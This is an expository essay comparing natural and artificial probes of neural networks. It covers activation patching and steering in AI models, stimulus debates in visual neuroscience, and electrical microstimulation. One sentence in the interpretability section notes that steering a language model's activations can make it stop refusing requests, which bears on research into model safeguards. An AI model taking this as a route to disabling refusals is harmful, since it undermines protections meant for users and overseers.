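# Natural and artificial probes of neural networks, in brains and in AI models

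## What makes a probe natural or artificial

Researchers probe a neural network by giving it an input, or changing something inside it, and observing what happens. Neuroscientists do this to brains, and interpretability researchers, who study how AI models compute their outputs, do it to artificial networks. Both fields use many probes that would never occur in the network's ordinary operation, such as striped patterns on a grey screen, pulses of current, computer-synthesized images, sentences built from a template, and internal activity copied from one run of a model into another. These probes give researchers control, but the network may respond to them through mechanisms it does not otherwise use. The experiment then measures a real effect that has little to do with how the network ordinarily works.

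(AI researchers also use the word "probe" for a small model trained to read a property off a network's activity. That is a different tool, and "activation classifier" is a clearer name for it.)

### Networks, and the two places to probe them

A brain's units are neurons, which send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along fibres to other neurons. Researchers usually summarise a neuron's activity as its firing rate. The units in an artificial network are simpler. Each one multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which gives the unit a threshold. The unit's output for a given network input is its activation. Artificial networks arrange their units in layers, each feeding the next, and a language model computes a long list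 of activations at every layer for every word or word-piece of its text. In both kinds of network, a circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation.

A researcher can probe a network by choosing its input, such as an image or text, or can keep the input the same and change the internal activity directly, which is called an intervention. In brains, researchers intervene with electrodes or with optogenetics, which means shining light on neurons genetically modified to respond to it. In AI models, they can overwrite any activation with any number. Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another run, ablation overwrites a unit's activation with a value meant to carry no information, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the model does.

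Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, give the standard reason for intervening in a network instead of only recording it, which is that causal conclusions need a variable that the experimenter sets independently of everything else. Recordings from an animal roaming its habitat yield only correlations, even between what it sees and how its neurons respond, because the animal's own movements help determine what it sees. If the experimenter presents sounds at random times, the links from sound to neural activity and from sound to behaviour become causal, but the link from neural activity to behaviour is still a correlation. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, also showed with toy examples and artificial networks that a unit's activity may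 not reflect its causal importance.

The activity of all the units at one moment can be pictured as a single point in a space with one axis for each unit. As the activity changes, the point traces a path. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee. Wiring and inputs keep these paths within a small region, the natural manifold (Jazayeri and Afraz call it the intrinsic manifold), which often has far fewer dimensions than there are units. Its dimensions are counted by how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it. The surface of a bowl has two, although it curves through three-dimensional space, and a neural manifold may likewise have few dimensions but bend through most of the space.

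There is evidence that the manifold reflects a constraint on the network and is more than a convenient way to plot data. Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a computer interface with their neural activity. The monkeys learned quickly when the task required patterns inside the manifold, and slowly or not at all when the patterns were outside it, according to the summary in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (2019).

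### Three senses of "natural"

People who call a probe natural may mean that its input occurs in the network's ordinary life or use. Whether an input is natural in this sense depends on the population of inputs considered, such as the scenes a macaque sees or the text that users send to a chatbot, including typing errors. Nobody has a complete description of such a population, so in practice researchers sample natural inputs instead of defining them. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, points out that natural images are a minute fraction of possible images. They share a characteristic balance of coarse and fine detail, but random images with the same balance look nothing like photographs.

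They may instead mean that the internal state is natural, meaning that some natural input would produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, examined a looser version of this test, asking whether any prompt, natural or not, could reproduce a steered state in a language model. Under standard assumptions about how such models are initialized and trained, they proved that almost surely none can. Prompts are strings from a finite vocabulary, so they produce a countable set of points in a continuous space, and shifting one of those points by a steering vector has probability zero of landing exactly on another. But the proof concerns exact equality, so nearly any change to the state fails the test, even one far too small to alter a single output. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models and found none that came close,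 though no search can cover the space of prompts. The test is useful only with a decision about how near to a natural state is near enough, and by what measure.

In the strictest sense, a state is natural if it is usual for this class of input and this context. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. If an intervention is supposed to make a network treat its input as class A, the resulting state counts as divergent when it falls outside the states that natural class-A inputs produce. For example, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the sentence "The king from Paris said that" to test whether a model continues with "he" or "she". Suppose a researcher copies the activations at "king" into a run on the same sentence about a queen. The copied activations are exactly those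 that a natural input produced, but the activations at later words may already contain information about a queen from earlier layers, and there may be no ordinary sentence that produces this mixture.

A single patch can also combine parts that each occur naturally into a state that does not. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost state, (*r*, 0), with the second coordinate of the top state, (0, *r*), gives the patched state (*r*, *r*). This state is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so lies outside the disc, although each unit has a value that it reaches in some natural state. Less extreme values can also give a state outside the disc, such as (0.8*r*, 0.8*r*). Grant and colleagues prove that some such pair exists for every shape of manifold except a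 box aligned with the axes, so enough patching of this sort will eventually produce a state off the manifold.

In a related point about brains, Jazayeri and Afraz argue that a pattern can be ordinary for the two neurons the experimenter controls but unnatural once a third neuron, whose activity normally varies with theirs, is included. Any intervention confined to some neurons breaks their correlations with the rest, so it is unnatural if one looks at enough of the brain. Whether a state is natural therefore depends on which units are considered.

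A strange input can also produce ordinary activity. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a vision model. They then started from white noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. All later stages then matched too, including the model's decision about what the picture showed. When the matched stage was a late one, many of these images still looked like noise, and people sorting them into 16 categories did little better than chance. Such an image is a thoroughly artificial input that produces nearly natural activations from the matched stage onward, but generally not before it.

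Even a crude intervention may occasionally produce a natural brain state. Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, trained two macaques to report when light stimulated about a cubic millimetre of their high-level visual cortex. They evolved images that the animals mistook for the stimulation. Most of these images showed distortions that no real object has, but an automatic scoring method rated 3 of 20 as natural, including one that showed the dog from the original image with its tongue out. The evidence is indirect because the team could not record the neurons and inferred the state of the brain from the images.

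The discussion so far considers each state at a single moment, but activity also moves through its manifold along typical paths. A normal pattern could therefore still occur at the wrong moment. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (2026) suggests distinguishing "on-dynamics" from "off-dynamics" interventions.

### From a changed output to a claim about mechanism

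Most experiments with probes serve an argument of the following form, where P is some part of the network:

1. The probe changed P.
2. The output changed as the hypothesis predicted.
3. So the change in P caused the change in the output.
4. The network uses the same route from P to the output on natural inputs.
5. So P does this work in ordinary operation.

The experiment can show that the output changed, but researchers usually assume that the change came through an ordinary route. According to Liu and Chen, much of the interpretability of AI models rests on this assumption. It fails when the probe activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive for natural states in the given context but affects the output under an intervention. The output may then be exactly what the hypothesis predicted, even though the hypothesis doesn't include the mechanism that produced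 it.

The inference can also go wrong at an earlier step. The probe may have changed more than P, as when current from an electrode excites fibres that merely pass through the area. Or P may matter only because it disturbs something else. If neurons of one type drive neurons of a second type, which control the behaviour, then stimulating the first type will change the behaviour even if those neurons have no special role in it.

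A correct causal finding can also be described wrongly. Jazayeri and Afraz recall an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio makes the sound noisy, was the transistor's job to reduce noise? In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did something similar by simulating a chip that ran video games and disabling its transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 made every game fail, but some transistors stopped only one game. It would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the missing function. The removals showed which transistors each game depends on, but very little about what any transistor does.

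The result may also hold only under the conditions the researcher tested. In the macaque experiment, stimulating the same spot produced very different distortions depending on the picture the animal was viewing.

Null results from interventions are no easier to interpret. In a study of mice that Jazayeri and Afraz discuss, switching off the premotor cortex on one side left the brain's preparation for movement intact because the other hemisphere compensated. That result alone might have suggested that the area was not involved. Switching it off on both sides badly disrupted the preparation, and the larger volume of silenced tissue did not explain the difference. Jazayeri and Afraz count null results from off-manifold interventions among the least informative.

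### A network with two inputs

A very small network shows why neither kind of probe is enough by itself. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, one hidden unit, *h* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5), and an output, *y* = *x*₁ + 2*h*. In normal use, the network receives only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Occurs naturally? | *h* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 1 |
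| (1, 0) | no | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 |

Someone who records only natural inputs sees *y* go from 0 to 1 as both inputs go from 0 to 1. The output might depend on *x*₁, on *x*₂ or on their average, and more natural data will not show which, because the two inputs never differ.

So the researcher tries (1, 0). Compared with (0, 0), only *x*₁ has changed, and *y* has risen, which proves that *x*₁ matters. But *y* has risen to 2, a value it never takes on natural inputs. Half of the rise comes through *h*, which no natural input activates, so a researcher who did not know about *h* would report an effect of *x*₁ twice its ordinary size. Comparing (1, 0) with (1, 1) could also mislead the researcher. *y* does fall as *x*₂ rises, which suggests that *x*₂ suppresses the output, but this fall never occurs between natural inputs.

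The input (0, 1) is as artificial as (1, 0) and as far from the natural inputs, but it gives the right answers. Comparing it with (1, 1) shows that *x*₁ changes the output by 1, and comparing it with (0, 0) shows no effect of *x*₂. A smaller change also works. Lowering *x*₂ from 1 to 0.6 while *x*₁ stays at 1 leaves *h* below its threshold and *y* at 1. Grant and colleagues use the term behavioural null-space for changes to internal activity that don't affect the output. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the activations of two units inside a larger network, lowering *x*₂ to 0.6 is an intervention in that null-space, and (1, 0) is a patched state, with one activation from each natural run.

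Possible causes vary together in natural probes, which confounds them. Separating them with an artificial probe can itself create effects. In this network, anyone can see *h* and check whether it is silent. Nobody has a list of the units to check in a brain or a large language model, so telling harmless interventions from misleading ones has become a research problem of its own.

How much the reading at (1, 0) misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. It proves that the network *can* output 2. The two natural inputs are enough to show what the network *does* in normal operation. It is harder to show *how* the network does it, that is, that *y* depends on *x*₁ and not on *x*₂ on natural inputs. This requires an artificial probe and some reason to believe that the probe did not activate anything that stays inactive on natural inputs.

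The same distinction matters for AI safety. Steering can make a language model stop refusing requests, which shows what someone with access to the model's internals can do. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that a user could get the same result by prompting alone. Victor makes a similar distinction in vision research, where the long dispute over gratings and photographs is partly about the purpose of the experiment. Natural stimuli are the obvious choice for learning how a system responds to those stimuli, but a much less obvious one for learning what it computes in general.

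What researchers already know about the system also matters. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment in which light focused on single cone cells in the human retina, a finer stimulus than the eye ever receives naturally, made people see a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. They consider the result extremely valuable, given everything else known about colour vision. But they suggest that if the study of colour had begun there, the field could have missed the basic principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

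## Gratings or photographs in the study of visual cortex

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing articles on how to study vision. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are vital to the field. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argued that researchers should build their models with artificial stimuli and use natural ones only to test them. Both pairs wanted a theory of how the visual system handles the scenes that animals encounter. Rust and Movshon based their argument on primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

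### Receptive fields and the standard models

A V1 neuron responds to light in one small patch of the visual field. The traditional description of its preferences is the linear receptive field, which assigns a weight to each point in the patch. It predicts the neuron's response by multiplying each point's difference from the average brightness by that point's weight and adding up the results. Where the weight is positive, light raises the response and darkness lowers it. Negative weights have the opposite effect. A neuron with a strip of positive weights between two negative strips therefore responds best to a bright bar lying along the positive strip. It also responds well to a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, if the stripes have the right angle, width and position. A full receptive field also has weights for the recent past, so it can describe a neuron's preference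 for one direction of motion over another.

Rust and Movshon describe an "old standard model", from about 1985, of two kinds of V1 cell. A simple cell takes a weighted sum of the light intensities in its patch of the image and fires only if the sum exceeds a threshold, much like a ReLU unit in an artificial network. A complex cell responds best to stripes of a certain angle and width, wherever they fall in the patch. The model gives it two sets of weights, identical except that one is shifted by a quarter of a stripe cycle, then squares the two sums and adds them. As a grating moves, the first sum varies as cos φ and the second as sin φ, where φ is the grating's phase. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the total is the same at every position. For both kinds of cell, the result sets a firing rate, and the model treats the timing of individual spikes as random.

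This model predicts how V1 neurons respond to bars, edges and gratings. According to Rust and Movshon, it also gives a credible account of checkerboards, random-dot textures and photographs. By 2005 researchers had found five things that it leaves out, and Rust and Movshon combined them into a "new standard model":

- Many cells need more sets of weights than the old model allows, and functions more general than a threshold or a square.
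- Three gain controls adjust the response to the average light level, the local contrast and the timing of other stimulation. They help explain why a pattern that evokes nothing by itself can weaken the response to another pattern.
- Responses adapt to the contrast of the recent past.
- Stimuli outside the receptive field can suppress the response to stimuli inside it.
- Over periods shorter than about 50 milliseconds, the spikes are not random in the way the old model assumes.

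Researchers had discovered most of these mechanisms separately, and in 2005 they had no method for measuring all of them in one cell. The new standard model summed up about 40 years of work on V1, but nobody could yet use it to predict what a particular neuron would do.

### The arguments of 2005

The case for natural stimuli began with the finding that models built on simple stimuli predicted responses to natural scenes poorly. Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated in 2005 that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. Olshausen summarized their reasoning in his part of Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review whose eight authors, including Dan and Rust, did not all agree. Electrodes tend to find neurons that fire often, so experiments may have missed as much as 60% of V1 neurons. For the neurons they did record, models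 typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Using the upper figure, models explained 40% of the behaviour of 40% of the neurons, or 16% of the total, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

In that estimate, every missed neuron counts as completely unexplained, although nobody knew whether the quiet neurons behave differently from the busy ones. Of the estimate's 84 missing percentage points, 60 come from the choice of neurons, and changing from gratings to photographs would not recover them.

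Olshausen's next premise was that simple stimuli can miss important aspects of a neuron's behavior. If a neuron is linear, its response to a combination of patterns is the sum of its responses to each, so a set of spots or gratings is enough to characterize it. A nonlinear neuron's response to a combination may differ from that sum. For example, the two-input network in the previous section outputs 2 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), but 1 for the two together, (1, 1). Experimenters can't try every combination, so Olshausen and Field proposed using those the animal encounters, assuming that these would reveal the nonlinearities relevant to vision.

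Rust and Movshon had a simpler explanation for the poor predictions. The experiments with natural scenes had tested variants of the old model, which lacks gain controls, adaptation and suppression from outside the receptive field. Natural scenes engage most or all of these mechanisms, so the old model would predict badly even if no unknown mechanisms were involved. They added that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model could not capture. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because nobody could fit the new model to a cell to test it. Rust and Movshon conceded that until someone could, it would be unclear whether known or novel mechanisms caused the poor predictions.

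They also pointed out that researchers had found all the extensions to the old model with synthetic rather than natural stimuli. This proves that simple stimuli can expose nonlinear mechanisms, but it is poor evidence that simple stimuli expose all of these mechanisms. As Felsen and Dan noted, most ideas about sensory processing came from experiments with simple stimuli, so most discoveries would have come from such experiments whichever method was better.

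The most persuasive argument for artificial stimuli is that they can help researchers find out why a model failed. Suppose someone fit the complete new model and it still mispredicted the responses to natural scenes. More natural scenes would confirm that something was missing without showing what. To find out, the researcher would need stimuli that vary one candidate mechanism at a time. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out their equations for the nerve impulse by clamping a cell's voltage. In their review, Carandini and colleagues cite this precedent and doubt that a natural-looking current would have led to the equations, even with modern computers.

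Theorists also use natural scenes to calculate which receptive fields would encode them best, then compare the results with real receptive fields. Rust and Movshon objected to this too, because the answer depends on what "best" means, such as using few active neurons or making the neurons' signals independent, and nobody knows which criterion applies to the brain. The objection is weaker when the experimenter sets the task, since the task helps define "best". In the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), Johannes Burge described calculating the best way to judge depth and speed from natural images. The resulting rules predicted human performance on both natural stimuli and the classic artificial ones. Burge thus started with natural stimuli and moved to artificial ones, the reverse of the order Rust and Movshon recommended.

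Olshausen thought the errors of V1 models were probably not due to missing gain controls alone. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity and mostly gets only the size wrong, which a gain control can correct. In V1, the models missed many bursts entirely and predicted others that never came, so he suspected that the wider network was affecting each neuron. The errors were less dramatic with still photographs. In one ferret experiment that the review describes, Smyth and colleagues flashed 500 photographs, and a purely linear model's predictions for the best-predicted simple cell had a correlation of 0.73 with its responses. There were no extreme outliers, even though the model had no threshold. The mismatch Olshausen described may depend on scenes that change over time.

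Rust and Movshon conceded that for neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, such as those in higher visual areas, natural stimuli "may be the best or even the only way to begin". They described discovery as having two phases, in which researchers first explore with whatever stimuli are effective and then test hypotheses with stimuli designed for the purpose. They placed V1 firmly in the second phase. Someone who accepts the 85% estimate has reason to place it in the first, so much of the disagreement over stimuli was about how much researchers already knew about V1.

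### Reverse correlation and correlated pixels

Rust and Movshon's main technical complaint concerned reverse correlation, the usual way of estimating a receptive field from complicated stimuli. The experimenter shows many random images, multiplies each one by the response it evoked, and averages the results. Points that drive the neuron stand out in the average, and points that do not affect it cancel out. This works for white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a pixel that has no effect on the neuron can still stand out in the average, because it tends to be bright when a neighbour that drives the neuron is bright.

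The error is easy to calculate for a linear neuron. If *s* is the image as a list of pixel values, with the mean subtracted, and *k* is the neuron's weights, then the response is *r* = *k*·*s*. The average of *s* times *r* is *Ck*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the images, the table of how each pixel varies with every other.

Take two pixels, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a neuron that responds to the first pixel only, so that *k* = (1, 0). Then

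*C* = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and *Ck* = (1, 0.9).

The raw estimate gives the second pixel, which the neuron ignores, almost as much weight as the first. Multiplying the estimate by the inverse of *C* recovers (1, 0) exactly if the averages are exact.

Real experiments have a limited number of images and noisy responses, and the correction amplifies the noise unevenly. If the response noise has variance σ² and there are *n* images, the corrected estimate has a variance of about σ²/(*n*λ) along each of two directions, where λ is the variance of the images in that direction. The value of λ is 1.9 along the normalized sum of the pixels and 0.1 along their difference. For white noise with the same pixel variance, λ is 1 in both directions. The variance of the estimate is therefore about 0.53 times the white-noise value along the sum but 10 times along the difference. Photographs give a more precise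 estimate of the two pixels' combined weight than white noise does, but a much less precise estimate of how that weight is divided between them, because the two pixels rarely differ much.

The imbalance gets much worse with more pixels. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) note in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that the largest and smallest values of λ for natural stimuli can differ by several orders of magnitude. Noise along the directions in which the images hardly vary can then dominate the estimate. A common remedy is to discard those directions, which reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error. In the two-pixel example, discarding the difference between the pixels gives an estimate of (0.5, 0.5) when the true weights are (1, 0).

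Natural images vary least in their fine detail. When Touryan and colleagues used natural images to map complex cells in cats, they corrected for correlations only up to a certain fineness of detail. That cutoff directly affected how fine the cells' preferred stripes appeared to be, so Carandini and colleagues left open whether the method could recover that preference.

Removing the correlations may still leave a bias if the neuron has a threshold. Lesica and colleagues simulated a neuron that weights two successive light levels by 0.3 and −0.15 and fires only if the sum is positive. They fed it uncorrelated values from an exponential distribution, which is skewed, as natural light levels are, with many low values and a few very high ones. Dividing by *C* changes nothing here, and the reverse correlation estimate works out to be proportional to (0.3, −0.055), which makes the inhibitory weight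 little more than a third of its true size.

Lesica and colleagues removed this second bias by weighting each stimulus according to how often it occurs relative to others of the same overall strength. This requires estimating the probability of each stimulus, which becomes harder as the number of pixels or time steps grows. The correction worked in their simulations of receptive fields with two values, but receptive fields in real experiments have roughly ten to a thousand, and for these the team had to add more adjustable settings.

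The difficulties that Rust and Movshon raised are real, but researchers can reduce them by collecting more data or making more assumptions. Another of their criticisms applies equally to white noise. Reverse correlation always fits some model, usually a version of the old standard one, and returns the best weights for that model even if the neuron works differently.

### Receptive fields that change with the stimulus

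David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, tested whether the receptive field stays the same when the stimulus becomes natural. They recorded V1 neurons in awake macaques and estimated a separate receptive field from each of three sets of movies. The first set imitated what a single neuron would receive while the animal looked freely around a black-and-white natural scene. The second showed gratings that changed rapidly at random. The third showed natural images in rapid random order, which kept their spatial structure but removed the natural timing.

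Each receptive-field estimate predicted responses to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the other kinds. Timing had a larger effect than spatial structure. With more natural timing, short-term adaptation increased and the weights over time changed shape. With more natural spatial structure, the patterns that excited a neuron stayed about the same, but those that inhibited it changed in complex ways. A grating experiment would therefore identify much of what excites a V1 neuron in ordinary vision but give an inaccurate picture of its inhibition and timing. Estimates from movies also predicted responses to gratings poorly, so a receptive field measured with natural stimuli is no more universal than one measured with gratings.

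In *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found that neurons in cat visual cortex had similar receptive fields with natural and random images, but responded more strongly to the same features in natural images. Any image is a sum of gratings, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its stripes). The extra sensitivity came from the regular phases of the gratings in natural images, not from their strengths. Edges arise where the stripes of many gratings line up, so a single grating cannot reproduce them.

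How reliably a neuron responds also depends on the stimulus. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* (2013) reports recordings from inside V1 cells in cats, in which natural scenes with simulated eye movements evoked few but highly repeatable spikes. This makes models harder to score, because no model can predict the part of a response that varies randomly between showings of the same stimulus. Researchers therefore often count only the explainable variance, the part that a perfect model could predict from the available data.

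Carandini and colleagues collected the scores that existed in 2005:

| Neurons and stimulus | What the models explained |
|---|---|
| Retina, white noise at a fixed contrast | about 80% of the variance |
| V1, simulated natural vision | about 20% of the total variance |
| V1, simulated natural vision, later model | about 40% of the explainable variance |
| V4, natural images | about 10% of the explainable variance |

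The figure for V4, a later stage of visual processing, came from unpublished work with a model that ignored timing. The rows differ in stimulus, model and measure, so they can't be read as a simple ranking of the areas. The retinal model got its high score on new noise of the same contrast as the noise used to fit it, and the review warns that changing almost any aspect of the stimulus would quickly degrade its performance. The review also found no attempt to build a V1 model with many of the known nonlinear mechanisms and test it on complex movies, the experiment that could have tested Rust and Movshon's explanation.

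Models improved after 2005. In *Model Constrained by Visual Hierarchy Improves Prediction of Neural Responses* (2016), for example, Antolík, Hofer and colleagues predicted responses to natural scenes better by fitting many V1 neurons together, using the fact that neighbouring neurons share inputs. The argument over stimuli continued. At the 2016 symposium, Movshon again defended lines, gratings and controlled textures as the way to test theories of vision, while Burge said that many models fit responses to artificial stimuli very well but generalize poorly to natural ones. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) still calls a limited set of simple stimuli inadequate for identifying the key properties of visual neurons.

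### Natural motion in the vestibular system

An experiment on the sense of balance tested the same neurons with both natural and artificial stimuli. In *Sensory adaptation mediates efficient and unambiguous encoding of natural stimuli*, Carriot, McAllister and colleagues (2022) recorded 28 neurons in the thalamus that pass information about head movement to the cortex, and 27 neurons in the vestibular nuclei, which feed the thalamus. The macaques sat with their heads fixed on a turntable. In some trials the turntable reproduced head rotations that the team had recorded during natural behaviour such as walking and jumping. In others it swung back and forth in a pure sine wave, at frequencies from 0.5 to 17 cycles per second.

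When the head moved in sine waves, the thalamic neurons reached their highest firing rate before the head reached its highest velocity. The same firing rate therefore corresponded to different velocities when the head was speeding up and slowing down, so the rate alone did not determine velocity. During natural motion, this lead disappeared and the firing rate followed velocity closely. The neurons in the vestibular nuclei kept their lead in both conditions, so the change must arise later in the pathway.

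Natural motion reached higher velocities than the sine waves did, but this alone does not explain the difference. When Carriot and colleagues analysed only the parts of the natural motion below 30 degrees per second, the signal was still less ambiguous than it was with sine waves. They also tried sine waves of steadily growing amplitude, which did not make the signal clearer. Anyone who had tested these neurons with sine waves alone, as researchers typically do, would have wrongly concluded that they signal head velocity ambiguously during natural rotation.

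The growing sine waves did reveal the probable mechanism. As the amplitude rose, the neurons became less sensitive, a form of gain control like the one for visual contrast. Carriot and colleagues built this into a model, fitted it to the responses to the growing sine waves, and used it to predict the responses to natural motion. The predictions matched closely, including the missing lead. The model could therefore explain an effect that only natural motion had revealed, even though it was fitted to responses to an artificial stimulus. Rust and Movshon had recommended almost exactly this procedure for V1.

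The natural condition was still partly artificial, because the turntable moved the animals passively. Earlier studies had found that the same kind of thalamic neuron responds much less when an animal turns its own head. The result therefore applies only to animals being moved in a natural pattern. How these neurons respond when an animal walks or jumps remains to be tested.

### Victor's common ground, and noise in V4

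Victor, writing in September 2026, thinks the two sides are closer than they appear. Both want to characterize a system over a wide range of inputs, using stimuli that drive its normal mechanisms. Jenny Read's work on depth perception in praying mantises, which she described at the 2016 symposium, is an extreme case of the compromise between these aims. A mantis strikes only when its prey seems to be at the right distance, so her images must be natural enough to provoke a strike. But to be sure that the mantis is using the difference between its two eyes' views, she may need images in which objects are visible only through that difference, which never happens with real prey.

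Victor treats the choice of simple stimuli as a choice of axes. For a linear neuron, a complete set of small spots and a complete set of gratings contain the same information, just as a map can use any pair of perpendicular directions. In practice, a small, brief spot must be very bright to evoke a measurable response, and such a flash is about the worst input for a neuron that is only approximately linear. Gratings vary smoothly and also provide a test of linearity. A linear system driven at one frequency responds only at that frequency, so activity at multiples of it reveals a nonlinearity.

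He argues, more speculatively, that natural images may have equally useful mathematical properties. One such property can already be derived. In natural images, the power at spatial frequency *f*, which measures how fine the detail is, falls roughly as 1/*f*². Someone who steps forward into a scene sees another natural scene, with everything ahead enlarged, so enlargement must leave the statistics unchanged. For a world of solid objects that hide one another, only a 1/*f*² spectrum meets this condition. But a full mathematical description of natural images is still a long way off.

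Synthetic textures already use the partial descriptions that exist. As *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024) explains, researchers pass a photograph of a texture through a simulated population of V1 cells and record statistics of the cells' outputs. They then adjust white noise until it has the same statistics. Matching all of them gives an image that often resembles the original, and matching only the power spectrum gives a noise image for comparison. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (2018) reports that the two kinds of image drive V1 neurons equally on average, while neurons in V2, the next area, respond more strongly to the naturalistic kind. The V1 result is in some tension with the extra sensitivity that Felsen and colleagues found in cats, although the species, images and measure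 all differed. For V2, the comparison shows which part of naturalness matters, which comparing photographs with gratings could not do.

A set of photographs can be a poor sample of the natural world. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, ran a simple model of V1 on a standard test of object recognition that used apparently natural images. The model should have done badly, but it beat the best systems of the time. Pinto and colleagues concluded that progress on uncontrolled natural images can be illusory, and designed a simpler test that covered more of the variation in real objects' appearance.

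The practical case for natural stimuli is much stronger in later visual areas than in V1. White noise has worked well in the retina and V1, where many neurons respond at least a little to a wide range of patterns. According to Victor, it misses critical aspects of what V4 neurons select for. Noise covers the space of possible images broadly, but so thinly that any particular kind of image almost never appears. If a neuron responded only when 30 particular black-or-white pixels all had the right value, about one random image in a billion would make it respond, or one every four months at 100 images per second. Real V4 neurons are less strict about individual pixels, but they can be narrowly tuned to combinations of features that are just as rare in noise. Photographs and images synthesized to drive a neuron contain such combinations far more often.

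## Electrical stimulation of the brain and the unidentified cells it activates

An electric current can make neurons fire regardless of their inputs, unlike an artificial image, which reaches the visual cortex through the eye and affects each cell on the way through its ordinary inputs. Researchers have used current to link brain regions to behaviour since 1870, when Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied it to the cortex of dogs and produced movements. In the modern method, intracortical microstimulation, a fine electrode inside the cortex delivers pulses that typically last 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, at up to about 100 microamps and at rates of tens to hundreds per second. The experimenter knows where the electrode is and how much current it delivers, but usually not which neurons fire.

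### What a current pulse does to tissue

A neuron normally fires after adding up inputs from many other cells. The spike starts close to the cell body and travels outward along the axon, the fibre that carries it to other cells. An electrode changes the voltage outside the cells, which can start a spike partway along an axon. For a straight axon, the push towards firing is proportional to how sharply the outside voltage curves along the fibre. This curvature is the voltage's second derivative, which physiologists call the activating function.

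Suppose a very small electrode delivers a negative pulse at a distance *d* from the axon. At a position *x* along the axon, measured from the point nearest the electrode, the outside voltage is *V* = −*A*/√(*x*² + *d*²), where *A* depends on the current and the tissue. Its second derivative is

*V*″ = *A*(*d*² − 2*x*²)/(*x*² + *d*²)^(5/2).

This is positive near the electrode, where the pulse excites the axon, and negative beyond *x* = *d*/√2 on either side, where the pulse inhibits it. At high currents, the inhibited stretches can block the new spike. The value directly opposite the electrode is *A*/*d*³, so it is eight times as large for an axon at half the distance.

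Axons tend to fire at lower currents than cell bodies. Many are insulated with myelin, and the membrane at the gaps in the myelin is dense with the sodium channels that start a spike. Most experimenters use pulses with a negative phase followed by a positive phase of the same size and length. Computer models suggest that this shape favours axons, while an uneven pulse with a weaker and longer negative phase favours cell bodies. In *Behavioral and Electrophysiological Effects of Cortical Microstimulation Parameters*, Bari, Ollerenshaw and colleagues (2013) compared the two shapes in the whisker area of rats' cortex. The uneven pulses had to be stronger, both for trained rats to detect them and for imaging to show the same cortical response. This fits the models, although neither measurement showed which cells fired. Bari and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that people have sometimes described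 the sensations from electrical stimulation as painful or unnatural because it activates axons.

A spike that starts near the cell body travels along the axon in one direction, because the membrane it has just crossed needs time to recover. If a pulse starts a spike in the middle of an axon, the spike travels both ways, to the axon's usual targets and back to the cell body. A pulse can therefore fire a neuron whose cell body is far from the electrode.

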